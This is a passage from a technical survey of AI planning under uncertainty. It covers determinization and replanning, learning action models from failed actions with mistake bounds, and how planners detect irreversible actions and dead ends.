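Pineda and Zilberstein also derived a way to calculate how well an agent that plans with a simplified model would perform in the real problem, taking replanning into account. They used this to choose the primary outcomes. Their experiments showed that determinization can work well, sometimes optimally, but that the most likely outcome is not always the right one to keep. Allowing a second primary outcome or planning for a few exceptions could improve on ordinary determinization.

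### Replanners with guarantees

Schmalz's planner, CoGNeRe, combines many all-outcomes plans into one policy. It assigns each plan a share of the agent's possible journeys and chooses the shares that minimize the total cost. The shares must add up to 1 and match the real probabilities of the outcomes. In the example with two possible rescues, the plan that uses the neighbor's ladder and the plan that uses the fire department's lift each get a share of 0.5. CoGNeRe rules out climbing alone because 40 percent of those journeys would never reach the goal.

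Listing every possible plan would take far too long, so CoGNeRe starts with a few and calculates the best share for each. It then solves an ordinary planning problem with adjusted costs to find another plan that would lower the total cost. When no such plan exists, the policy is optimal. If CoGNeRe has to stop early, it can give a lower bound on the optimal cost, which shows how far the current policy could be from optimal.

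Schmalz's preliminary tests suggest that CoGNeRe usually takes longer than RFF to produce a useful policy but soon finds better ones. The work focused on problems in which the agent can never return to an earlier state, for example because each step uses fuel or time. Loops made larger problems difficult for the method, and retrying a slipped pickup creates this kind of loop.

In August 2026, Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, showed that a determinized map can preserve the optimal policy if the planner gives its connections the right costs. Their method applies to a robot that sometimes slips sideways. For each action *a* in state *s*, they use the cost

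*w*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) − *V*(σ(*s*, *a*))

where *c* is the average cost of the action itself, *P* gives the probabilities of the possible next states *s*′, *V* is the lowest expected cost from a state to the goal, and σ(*s*, *a*) is the state that the action is supposed to reach. The last two terms add the expected penalty for ending up somewhere else.

If each action has a cost of 1 and a fatal fall has a cost of 80, climbing alone has a cost of 1 + 0.4 × 80 = 33. Calling and then using the ladder has a cost of 2. The determinized map contains only the safe climb, but the climb's cost now includes the risk of a fatal fall.

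Arief and colleagues proved that Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, returns an optimal policy if no *w* is negative and the goal is reachable from every state when all actions go as intended. A negative *w* would mean that taking the action is better than already being in the state it is supposed to lead to, for example because a slip might land the robot at the goal. In their tests, no *w* was negative at slip probabilities of up to 30 percent.

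*V* is unknown at the start because it is what the planner has to compute. The program DORA therefore starts with an estimate of *V*, calculates the costs *w*, runs Dijkstra's algorithm and uses the result to improve the estimate. It also learns the average cost of each action from experience.

Arief and colleagues tested DORA in a simulated warehouse, where the robot could drive through an area with people or take a longer way around. While learning, DORA had 17 times fewer collisions than ordinary determinization and replanning. Across this and three other benchmarks, it performed as well as a learner that used the full probabilities and used 4.5 to 19.3 times less computation for planning. But the robot only had to learn the costs, because the researchers gave it the map and the probability of slipping.

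### What is still competitive

Little and Thiebaux's critique influenced the design of later competitions. *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024) compared newer planners on 12 domains from the 2011 and 2014 competitions. All of these planners choose a new action after every step. GurobiPlan replaces each random quantity with its average and passes the resulting problem to a commercial optimizer. JaxPlan draws random outcomes and gradually adjusts its actions to improve the expected result. PROST, which won both competitions, builds a tree of possible futures and uses a determinization only for its initial estimates.

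The table gives average scores for five of the domains, with five seconds of computation per decision. A score of 1 matches the best result of any planner, and 0 means no better than doing nothing or acting at random.

| Domain | GurobiPlan | JaxPlan | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Crossing Traffic | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
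| Academic Advising | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Wildfire | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

PROST was best in 10 of the 12 domains. GurobiPlan did poorly in Navigation, which was designed to lead planners into dead ends if they consider only the most likely outcome. It did best in Academic Advising, where the planner has to work backward from the required courses through their prerequisites.

Replanning has remained more competitive than determinization. In the 2023 competition, a version of JaxPlan that did not replan lost to the winner, DiSProD. Later, a version that did replan generally beat DiSProD on seven of the competition's domains, most of which include continuous quantities such as speed or temperature. Gimelfarb and colleagues left FF-Replan out of this comparison because it does not fit the language that the competitions have used since 2011.

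FF-Replan is still used where computing power is limited. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) describes a mobile robot that has to find an umbrella and put it in a bag. The robot plans as if each object were in its most likely location, and replans if an object isn't there. The researchers chose FF-Replan because it needs little computation and has performed well on similar problems.

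A newer planner, POrTAL, can often do better on such searches. Conway, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that has to bring a cup to the kitchen. The cup has an 80 percent chance of being on a desk and a 20 percent chance of already being near the kitchen. FF-Replan sends the robot straight to the desk, so one time in five it makes the trip for nothing. It would be better to look in the kitchen on the way. POrTAL makes determinized plans for several possible locations and combines them in a search tree, focusing on points where an observation could show that a plan's assumption is wrong. With limited computing time, it generally reached the goal in fewer steps than both FF-Replan and POMCP, an established tree-search planner, especially when uncertainty was moderate.

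### When the probabilities have to be learned

All the planners in the competitions received the correct probabilities. FF-Replan discarded them, and later methods used them to fix its mistakes. An agent that learns its model from recorded trajectories was never given the correct probabilities, so it can't go back to them.

Simple determinization is more attractive to a learner than the competition results suggest, because the learner only needs to know which outcome is more likely. Suppose a pickup works 80 percent of the time and the log contains ten attempts. There is about a 97 percent chance that most of them succeeded, in which case the learner will correctly identify success as the more likely outcome. But the formula that Juba and Stern use for their probability ranges, with a 5 percent chance of error, gives a margin of 43 percentage points for ten attempts, which is too wide to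 help much in weighing risks.

The all-outcomes version needs only a list of possible outcomes, but that list may be incomplete if the log contains no example of a rare one, such as a crushed package. The planner then can't include that outcome, however it handles probabilities.

The more sophisticated methods have the same problem. Suppose a learner has watched three people climb down from the roof without a ladder, and all three survived. If the risk of a fatal fall is 40 percent, three out of three climbers will survive about 22 percent of the time. If the learner uses the observed frequencies, its model will give the climb a 100 percent chance of success. Hindsight optimization will then never sample a fall, and a reduced model will contain no exception for it. Plans from both methods will use the climb, since it takes one action instead of two.

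Replanning can still help when a learned model is roughly right. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) tested a planner that learned its actions from a robot's interactions with objects. Replanning raised the success rate from 82 to about 91 percent on tasks with two actions, and from 60 to about 72 percent on tasks with five. Almost all of the gain came from observing the real state partway through a task, which kept small prediction errors from accumulating. When the symbolic planner failed, it was usually because the robot had never learned an action the task required, and replanning is unlikely to help with that.

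## Learning from failed actions with an optimistic model

An agent that replans with a faulty model can repeatedly fail in the same way. To correct the model, it first has to recognize that the model is at fault. A single failure could be due to chance, but repeated failures soon make chance an unlikely explanation.

Suppose Pickup(B) works 80 percent of the time when its real preconditions hold. Before the first attempt, the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the action has a precondition that is missing from the model and currently false. This probability rises to 36 percent after one failure, 74 percent after two, and 93 percent after three. By then, the agent should be looking for the missing precondition.

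*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) describes XENON, a video game agent that uses a simple version of this reasoning. XENON counts how often each action has succeeded and failed for each item it tries to obtain. It avoids actions that keep failing and tries others. If the failures persist, it treats its stored requirements for the item as wrong, revises them, and resets the item's counts so that it can try the actions again.

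Agents can get stuck if nothing directs them toward interactions they know little about. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The researchers switched off the part of the program that provides this direction. In four games, the agent then repeated similar moves or arrangements of blocks while other objects remained untested.

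### What a failed action reveals

*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2008) gives the example of a locked door and three keys. The agent can't tell by looking which key fits, so it starts with three possible action models, one for each key. If the first two keys fail, only the third model is left, so the agent knows that the third key opens the door before trying it.

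A failed action usually has more possible explanations. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, give the general rule for STRIPS actions. Let *Q* be the set of facts that might be preconditions of an action, and let *s* be the state in which the agent tries it:

- If the action fails, at least one fact in *Q* \ *s* is a real precondition.
- If the action succeeds, no fact in *Q* \ *s* is a precondition.

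Suppose the agent tries Pickup(B) while the truck is at A and the package is at B. The pickup fails, and the agent has no prior knowledge of its preconditions. Five facts are false in this state: "truck at B", "truck at C", "package at A", "package at C" and "package in truck". At least one of them must be a precondition. Later, the truck is at B with the package still there, and the pickup succeeds. Four of the five facts were also false this time, so they can't be preconditions. The remaining fact, "truck at B", must be one.

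The success alone could not have proved that "truck at B" is a precondition, because Pickup(B) might have worked from anywhere. A safe learner therefore requires "truck at B" as a precaution. Only a failure can prove that a condition is necessary. The agent still doesn't know whether "package at B" is a precondition, because the package was at B in both attempts.

Weber and Bryce built an agent, Goalie, that records these conclusions in a logical formula. Goalie receives no signal when an action fails. They assume that an inapplicable action leaves the state unchanged, so when nothing changes, Goalie infers that the action either failed or worked but had no effect in that state. Goalie replans when the formula implies that the next action will fail or that an earlier one did.

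They also tested whether such an agent should plan optimistically. Their planner, DeFault, counts the ways in which uncertain preconditions and effects could make a plan fail, and uses this count to favor plans with fewer of them. Across four domains, an optimistic version that ignored these risks solved 1,751 problems, while a version that considered them solved 1,075. But the version that considered the risks found the more robust plan 629 times, compared with 155 times for the optimistic version.

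When Goalie carried out the plans, considering the risks generally led to fewer failures and, on problems that took around 100 steps, fewer actions. On runs of more than ten seconds, however, the optimistic version was often faster overall, sometimes by a factor of ten. Optimism is therefore a reasonable choice if failures do little harm and computing time is limited.

### Planning with a limited number of mistakes

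Ideally, an agent that learns from failures would need only a limited number of them. Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern proved in *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (2011) that such a limit exists for some types of action models. They call their approach mistake-bounded planning.

The learner keeps the most general model that is consistent with what it has observed. This model contains every step ⟨*s*, *a*, *s*′⟩ that the evidence has not ruled out, so it may list several results for the same action in the same state. As in all-outcomes determinization, the planner can choose whichever result helps. The agent then works as follows:

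1. It receives a problem and makes a plan with the optimistic model.
2. It carries out the plan and compares each new state with the predicted one.
3. At the first wrong prediction, it stops and removes from the model whatever led to that prediction.
4. It continues with the next problem, using the corrected model.

In one version, the model consists of rules of the form "action: condition → result". Each rule may mention at most *k* variables, and any variable that the result doesn't mention stays the same. The model starts with every possible rule. For the truck problem, *k* = 2 is enough, because the real rule for Pickup(B) mentions only the positions of the truck and the package.

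The first plans are absurd. Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to deliver the package to C. The model contains a rule by which Move(A, B) puts the package at C, so the planner may propose that single action as the whole plan. The truck drives to B, but the package doesn't move. The learner then deletes every rule for Move(A, B) that applied in the starting state and predicted an effect that didn't occur. It keeps the correct rule, "truck at A → truck at B".

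The learner finds preconditions in the same way. If the agent tries Pickup(B) with the truck at A, the rule "package at B → package in truck" makes a wrong prediction, and the learner deletes it. The learner keeps the more specific rule "truck at B, package at B → package in truck" because it did not apply.

The learner never deletes a correct rule, because a correct rule never makes a wrong prediction. Every plan that would work in the real world therefore remains available to the planner. If the planner is complete and finds no plan, the problem has no solution.

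This argument only requires the set of possible models to include what Mehta and colleagues call an adequate model, which makes no false predictions and contains a working plan for every solvable goal of the kind the agent will receive. An adequate model need not describe the world fully. They compare it to a driver who can get everywhere in a city while knowing only one route to each place.

The limit on mistakes follows from the same procedure. Each faulty plan relies on at least one wrong rule, and the learner deletes that rule for good. The agent therefore can't make more faulty plans than there were rules at the start. With |*A*| actions, *n* variables and |*D*| possible values per variable, the number of rules is at most

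|*A*| · Σ C(*n*, *i*) (|*D*| + 1)²ⁱ, summed over *i* = 1 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* variables. Each chosen variable can have any of its values, or go unmentioned, in both the condition and the result. For a fixed *k*, this number grows polynomially with *n*.

The limit on the number of faulty plans can still be very large. With 20 true-or-false variables and *k* = 2, it is 15,570 for each action. With *k* = 3, it is about 847,000. With *k* = 4, it exceeds 32 million, but there are only about a million states, so an agent that memorized the action's result in each state would have a better guarantee. These are worst cases, and one failure often removes many rules at once.

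The theorem also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. An agent may solve a thousand problems and then fail at the next one because it requires an untested rule. Mehta and colleagues propose a second method, planned exploration, for agents that must not fail after a training period. The agent sets itself practice problems that lead to states where the model predicts two different results for the same action, and tries the action there. The number of planning attempts is again polynomial, but the proof assumes that the agent can always return to states it has left.

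### The opposite error from a safe model

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* describes safe models as approximations of the world from below, since they may lack possible steps, and optimistic models as approximations from above, since they may contain impossible ones. If the assumptions behind each model hold, the two differ as follows:

| | Safe model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| The planner finds a plan | The plan works | The plan may fail |
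| The planner finds no plan | A plan may still exist | No plan exists |
| How the model improves | Someone demonstrates an action the model would have ruled out | The agent's own plan fails |
| What the theory limits | The number of trajectories needed to solve most problems | The number of faulty plans |

An agent that learns without a teacher needs any errors in its model to be optimistic, because it can correct them when its actions fail. Mehta and colleagues conclude that such an agent can't recover if its model wrongly forbids an action, since it will never try that action.

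The optimistic guarantee relies on deterministic actions. Suppose the truck is at B with the package in front of it, and the gripper slips. The pickup rule's prediction was wrong, so the learner deletes the rule. From then on, the planner may report that deliveries are impossible.

### A million failures, or at most 800

Even in a deterministic world, learning from failures can take far too long. In *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, Walsh and Littman (2008) showed that an agent can't learn STRIPS actions efficiently from its own experience if the preconditions can be any length, but can if they are short.

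Suppose a world has 20 facts, each either true or false. A literal is a requirement that one particular fact be true, or that it be false, so there are 40 literals. In the worst case, an action's precondition contains a literal for every fact, so the action works in only one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Each failure rules out only the current state, so an optimistic learner can fail 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 times before it knows which state is right. Mehta and colleagues compare this to guessing an unknown password.

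Now suppose the learner knows that the precondition has at most two literals. The number of possible preconditions is much smaller:

| Number of literals | Possible preconditions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 40 |
| Two, about different facts | 760 |
| Total | 801 |

The optimistic learner tries the action only in states that satisfy at least one of the remaining candidates. A failure eliminates every candidate that the state satisfied, but it never eliminates the real precondition. The learner can therefore fail at most 800 times. The first failure eliminates 211 candidates: the empty precondition, 20 single literals and 190 pairs.

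For other kinds of conditions, an optimistic learner fails far less often than a cautious one has to ask for the answer. Mehta and colleagues consider the reverse of the password case, an action that works in every state but one. An optimistic learner assumes that the action always works, fails at most once and then knows the exception. A learner that has to be certain before predicting can't rule out that the next state is the exception, so it may have to ask in nearly all of the million states.

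Demonstrations solve the password problem. Walsh and Littman proved that an agent can learn STRIPS actions efficiently, with preconditions of any length, if it can ask a teacher for a solution whenever it needs one. In the example with 20 facts, one successful demonstration reduces the possible literals from 40 to 20, because a literal that was false when the action succeeded can't be a precondition. A cautious learner keeps the remaining 20 as requirements. If it later finds no plan, and the teacher's solution uses the action in a state where some of these requirements are false, the learner can remove at least one of them. This can happen at most 20 times, so the learner needs at most 21 informative demonstrations of the action.

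An agent with only one demonstration could also find out by experiment which of the 20 remaining literals are preconditions. For each literal, it would try the action in a state where only that literal is false. The action will fail if and only if the literal is a precondition. Twenty trials are enough if the agent can change each fact separately. This isn't possible for every fact, because a truck can't move to B, for example, and still be at A.

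### Acting before the explanation is certain

After a few failures, several corrections to the model may still fit the evidence. An agent can commit to one of them or keep them all and weigh their predictions. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, compared the two options on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and a hidden rule about four on/off settings determines whether a stage works.

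The controller starts with six observations and a wrong rule for each stage. The language model GPT-6 Astra then proposes a corrected rule that fits those observations. In each job, the controller chooses among four combinations of settings. It can also use a backup that always works but costs 8, more than most successful attempts. If an attempt fails, the job's cost includes both the attempt and the backup.

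The proposed rule was completely right for only 16 of the 48 stages. A controller that treated it as certain had a total cost of 9,227 over 1,536 jobs. Another controller gave half of the probability to the proposed rule and spread the other half evenly over all the rules that fit the observations. Its total cost was 9,030, about 2 percent lower. Compared with the first controller, its costs were lower on eight devices, higher on nine and the same on seven.

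In a second experiment, the controllers also learned from the results of their jobs, with 64 jobs in a row on each device. This time, the best approach was not to favor the language model's rule at all:

| Starting belief | Extra tests | Total cost | Jobs sent straight to the backup | Wrong proposed rules disproved (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on the proposed rule | None | 8,500 | 741 | 16 |
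| Half on the proposed rule | Up to four per device | 8,069 | 627 | 25 |
| Equal for all fitting rules | None | 7,960 | 571 | 30 |

The controller that favored the proposed rule used the backup more often, and a job that goes straight to the backup reveals nothing about the device, so half of the wrong rules survived. Excessive confidence in a wrong rule kept the controller from making the attempts that would have disproved it, which is a milder form of the mistake that an agent without a teacher can't correct. Running a few deliberate tests made up for most of the difference. Trying more settings during ordinary work had a slightly lower total cost, but the difference between those two totals is too small to be reliable with 24 devices.

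*EMPIRIC* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot that plans with a simulator program it can edit. The robot's software lists the expected results of each step in a plan and stops if something else happens, such as two glued blocks coming apart when they should rise together. It can then change the plan, gather more information, adjust its estimates or rewrite part of the simulator. Experiments count toward the same step limit as ordinary work, so each one leaves fewer steps for the task.

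### Choosing actions for what they reveal

OHCAM, which Jewett and colleagues presented in August 2026, learns without needing a plan to fail first. It has no task during training and picks the actions whose outcomes it is least able to predict. It learns actions whose effects depend on the situation and may involve other objects. For example, wiping a plate with a wet sponge leaves water on the plate, and wiping a plate that has a can on it knocks the can off.

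OHCAM keeps many hypotheses about each precondition and effect, and gives each one a weight of

α^(number of conditions) × ε^(number of wrong predictions)

On the robot, α and ε were both 0.1, so an additional condition lowers a hypothesis's weight as much as one wrong prediction does. Suppose the robot has wiped ten plates, and water appeared on the three that it wiped with a wet sponge. The hypothesis that wiping never leaves water has no conditions and three wrong predictions, so its weight is 0.001. The hypothesis that wiping leaves water if the sponge is wet has one condition and no wrong predictions, so its weight is 0.1, a hundred times as large.

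A chance failure therefore reduces a correct hypothesis's weight by a factor of ten instead of eliminating it, and later successes can restore its lead by lowering its rivals' weights. In simulations without noise, Jewett and colleagues set ε so low that one wrong prediction practically eliminated a hypothesis, as in Mehta's method.

OHCAM keeps the number of hypotheses manageable by starting with simple ones, such as "this action always adds the fact", and adding conditions only when the data require them. To choose an action, it simulates up to 1,000 sequences of four actions, for at most five seconds. It looks for actions for which the likely hypotheses predict different outcomes, and takes the first action of the most informative sequence. An action that might fail is useful to try because its outcome gives information about the preconditions. It is less useful if failure is very likely,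 because a failed action gives no information about effects.

After 100 training actions in each of six simulated domains, OHCAM's models solved nearly all the test tasks except in CityCar, where one effect occurs only when the agent destroys a road with a car on it, which rarely happens during training. OLAM, an earlier program, also chooses its own experiments but can't represent effects that depend on the situation. It solved 20 percent of the tasks in one domain and none in the other five.

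OHCAM's choice of actions mattered as much as how it learned from them. It did far worse when it learned from random actions. With its own experiments, it reached about the same success rate within 100 actions as it did with expert demonstrations, so well-chosen experiments could replace demonstrations on these domains. Other learning programs also did better with the data OHCAM had collected than with random data.

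A failed action matters more in testing than in training. In training, it uses up one of the 100 attempts but provides an observation. The agent moves to a new training problem after 25 actions, so even a dead end wastes at most the rest of those 25. In the tests, the agent executes a finished plan without monitoring or replanning, and a single failed action counts as failing the task. The high scores therefore reflect accurate learned models rather than good recovery from errors. In all six domains, every action that the models allowed in a separate set of test states was in fact applicable.

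Agents that must learn while acting don't always get a training period, and if a failed action ends the attempt, they can't use the information from that failure in the same attempt. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examined older language models, including GPT-4o, in an environment where violating an action's precondition ends the attempt. This happened in about two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. The models could check the current state before acting, but did so for only 7 percent of their actions. GPT-4o solved at most 40 percent of the solvable tasks when acting step by step, compared with 77.5 percent when it wrote the whole plan in advance.

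Jewett and colleagues also tested OHCAM on a real robot arm, using one set of tasks with magnetic blocks and another that involved cleaning plates. In each set, the robot carried out 250 actions in 45 to 75 minutes, and about 5 percent of them failed because of perception errors. The learned models then solved all ten block tasks and all five cleaning tasks, while a simple model without the situation-dependent effects solved 20 percent of the block tasks and 40 percent of the cleaning tasks. The researchers repeated any test that failed because of a perception or movement error, so these results too measure the quality of the models rather than the robot's reliability.

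Failures in the laboratory did little harm partly because people were there to limit the damage. Someone had to reset the objects between trials, and a supervisor watched all the experiments because some actions have effects that the robot can't undo. For example, placing a block on another with a magnetic block in between puts excessive strain on the robot's joints. In *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, a workshop paper on mistake-bounded planning, Mehta and colleagues say that their method is for settings where mistakes have relatively minor consequences, and that it would be unreasonable for learning to fly a real helicopter, for example.

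## When an error cannot be undone

The cost of a faulty plan depends mainly on the state in which it leaves the agent. In the delivery problem, an error can have four kinds of consequences:

| Consequence | Example | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | The truck tries to pick up the package from the wrong place | Make another plan from the same state |
| The state changes, but the agent can restore it | The truck drives to the wrong place on a two-way road | Drive back and continue |
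| The goal is out of reach | The truck takes a one-way descent to C without the package | Give up on this delivery |
| There is harm beyond the goal | The truck runs off the descent and hits someone | Limit the damage |

The same model error can have different consequences. If the truck drives to C without the package because of a false effect in the model, it can go back if the road is two-way, but the delivery has failed if the road is a one-way descent.

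Failures that change nothing are also less common in the physical world than in planning models. Weber and Bryce assume that an inapplicable action leaves the state unchanged. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a counterexample in which a robot fails to put down a container properly and leaves it tilted or only partly supported. Before trying again, the robot has to check whether the action is still possible.

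### What learning theory assumes about mistakes

According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. This covers only the first two rows of the table. Some theorems assume that someone periodically resets the agent, and others that every state is reachable from every other. Others make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has made an irreversible error still counts as successful if it does as well as it can afterwards.

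The guarantees for optimistic learners depend on similar assumptions. In the mistake-bounded planning of Mehta and colleagues, a problem generator puts the simulator into a new starting state for each problem, so a dead end lasts only until the next problem. Their second method, planned exploration, has no such generator. Its proof assumes that the states form separate groups, called strongly connected components. The agent can get from any state to any other within a group, and no action leads from one group to another.

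The original truck problem meets this condition because its 12 states form a single group. Now suppose that a two-way road joins A and B, and that the only road to C is the one-way descent from B. The states then form five groups, and a truck that drives down to C cannot return to the group it left, so the theorem no longer applies.

An optimistic agent could easily make this mistake, since its first plans may have the truck drive straight to C without the package. The agent corrects its model after the failure, but the truck is now stuck. A limit on the total number of mistakes doesn't protect an agent when a single mistake can be irreversible.

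Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current state. The agent asks when its state is unlike those it knows, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. It therefore never has to try a disastrous action to learn that it is disastrous. They prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the mentor's results, approaches zero over time, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

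However, progress can be extremely slow. If *n* numbers describe a state, the bound on the total loss after *T* steps grows in proportion to *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the bound on the average loss therefore takes 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for *n* = 1 and about 4.2 million times as many for *n* = 10.

### Testing whether an action can be undone

An agent with an action model can check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general definition of reversibility. An action *a* is reversible in a set of states *S* if, for every state *s* in *S* where *a* is applicable, some sequence of actions leads from the state after *a* back to *s*. It is uniformly reversible if the same sequence, called a reverse plan, works for all these states.

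For example, Move(B, A) always undoes Move(A, B) if the road between A and B is two-way. Suppose instead that on some days only the direct road back is open, and on others only the detour through C. The move is still reversible, but not uniformly, because neither route works every day.

In general, checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning. Morak and colleagues found that even when the reverse plan must be reasonably short, the check is harder than finding an ordinary plan of similar length. A shortcut exists for actions that a single reverse plan can undo in every state. If states are described by variables, the planner only has to consider the variables in the action's precondition. For Pickup(B), these are the positions of the truck and the package, so the positions of other trucks and packages don't matter. The planner starts with the truck at B and the package on board,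 looks for a way to get the package back to B, and finds Unload(B).

The shortcut also shows why some actions fail the test. Suppose a program can overwrite a file whatever the file contains. Two states that differ only in the file's contents then become the same state, and no single reverse plan can restore both. The program can undo the change only if it kept a copy or can get the old contents elsewhere.

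*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) extended the definition to actions with placeholders. A designer can then establish once that unloading undoes loading, instead of checking every combination of truck, package and place. Determining whether an action is reversible is undecidable if any formula of first-order logic can define the set of states, meaning that no program can answer every case. It becomes decidable when the objects are known in advance. Checking for a single reverse plan that works everywhere is no harder than for actions without placeholders.

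*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, draws a further distinction for actions with uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if the agent can undo it with luck, and strongly reversible if the agent is certain to undo it eventually. In the paper's example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window in a draft may break it, and nothing in the model can repair it, so opening the window is only weakly reversible. If the window can't break when the door is closed, opening it is strongly reversible, because the agent can close the door first and then the window.

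This certainty depends on every possible outcome having some chance of occurring on each attempt. That may not be true if the model is missing a precondition, as with the faulty Pickup(B).

Med and colleagues tested the actions in 20 benchmark domains for reverse policies that work in every state. On average, they classified about 35 percent of a domain's actions as weakly reversible, and 32 percent as strongly reversible too. They classified 33 percent as irreversible and could not classify the rest. The shares varied widely. In Miner, 158 of 179 actions were strongly reversible, while in Triangle Tireworld all 11 were irreversible.

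Triangle Tireworld also shows why an agent shouldn't refuse every irreversible action. Its roads are one-way, so an agent that did so could never leave its starting point. Yet in the standard version, a careful planner can reach the destination with certainty. The agent needs to know whether it can still reach the goal after an action, even if it can't return to the start.

### Dead ends and the chance of success

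When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can calculate the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, *P*\*(*s*), from each state *s*. It is 1 in a goal state, and elsewhere

*P*\*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *P*\*(*s*′)

where *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state where *P*\* is zero.

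The calculation can go wrong when the agent can move in circles. Suppose the truck can drive between two places forever but can't reach the goal from either. If a program starts by giving both places a probability of 1 of reaching the goal, the equation still holds, because each place's value is calculated from the other's. Starting with zeros avoids this error, but many efficient search methods need an optimistic starting estimate, so they have to find and remove such loops.

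Many planners minimize expected cost instead of maximizing the chance of success. This does not work if every plan could lead to a dead end, because the expected cost of reaching the goal is then infinite for all of them. Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to compare plans in this case.

One is to assign a finite penalty, *D*, to giving up. Their example is a person who remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight with a connection might not, but it is much cheaper and may well be the better choice, because arriving late loses only the price of the ticket. The planner adds an action that costs *D* and ends the task, so no state has an expected cost above *D*.

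The second way treats a dead end as infinitely bad. For climbers on Mount Everest, the planner first finds the plans with the highest chance of reaching the top alive. Among these, it chooses the one with the lowest expected cost when the climb succeeds.

The two criteria agree if the finite penalty is high enough. Suppose one action costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of ending in a dead end, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the penalty *D* is 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, and the planner might choose either. With any higher penalty, it chooses the safe action. Kolobov and colleagues know of no general way to calculate a sufficient penalty in advance, but a guess of 500 gave the right policy on all 21 of their test problems. Planning with this penalty was at least ten times faster than planning with an infinite one.

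Neither criterion distinguishes a lost delivery from an injured bystander unless the designer builds in the difference. A planner that only maximizes the chance of reaching the goal rates a truck stranded at C and a truck that has hit someone as equally bad.

Planners also use quick tests to find dead ends without calculating *P*\* exactly. A common test ignores everything that actions delete and lets the planner choose each action's outcome. If the goal is still unreachable, the state must be a dead end. If the truck is at C, the package is at B and no road leads out of C, the test finds no way to get the truck to B, so it rules out the pickup.

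This test can miss dead ends. Suppose the truck is at B with fuel for one drive, and the package is at A and has to go to C. The delivery takes two drives, but the test ignores the fuel the first one uses. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) therefore compares the remaining budget with a lower bound on the budget needed to reach the goal. Here the remaining budget is one drive and the lower bound is two, so the planner can discard the state.

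On 1,089 benchmark problems, Steinmetz and colleagues' search method solved more problems than a basic calculation over all states. The improvement was 9 percent without dead-end detection and 12 percent with it. They also saved time by asking only whether the chance of success exceeds a given threshold. A security team, for example, may want to know whether an attacker has more than a 1 percent chance of reaching a server with customer data. The planner can stop as soon as its upper or lower bound on that chance is enough to answer the question.

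### When the test uses a learned model

All these tests assume that the action model is correct. If it is learned, the reliability of the answer depends on the direction of the model's errors. As with plans, the agent can trust a safe model that contains a route and an optimistic model that contains none. For actions with certain outcomes, and under the assumptions behind each model, this gives:

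| Result of the test | With a safe model | With an optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| There is a way back | True | May be false |
| There is no way back | May be false | True |
| The goal is still reachable | True | May be false |
| The state is a dead end | May be false | True |

In the earlier example, SAM learned Move(A, B) from two trajectories, neither of which included the drive back. A reversibility test using SAM's model would therefore classify the move as irreversible, even though the truck can turn around. With an optimistic model, the test would wrongly classify the one-way descent as reversible, because the model allows Move(C, B) until the truck tries to drive up from C. An agent that needs assurance before it acts therefore needs the safe model.

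When outcomes are uncertain, the learned probabilities also matter. Suppose a log contains 200 pickups and no crushed packages. The risk could still be as high as 1.5 percent per pickup, by the bound that Juba and Stern use. If a crushed package counts as failure, a planner that uses this bound can count on only about an 86 percent chance of completing ten pickups (0.985¹⁰). A planner that uses the observed frequency would put the chance at 100 percent.

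Reversibility tests also cover only the facts in the model. A program may "undo" an email by deleting its own copy. If all the model records about the message is whether it is in the outbox or the sent folder, the earlier state may appear to be restored, but the recipient can still read the message. The undetected contamination in SIMMER's kitchens would cause the same kind of error.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

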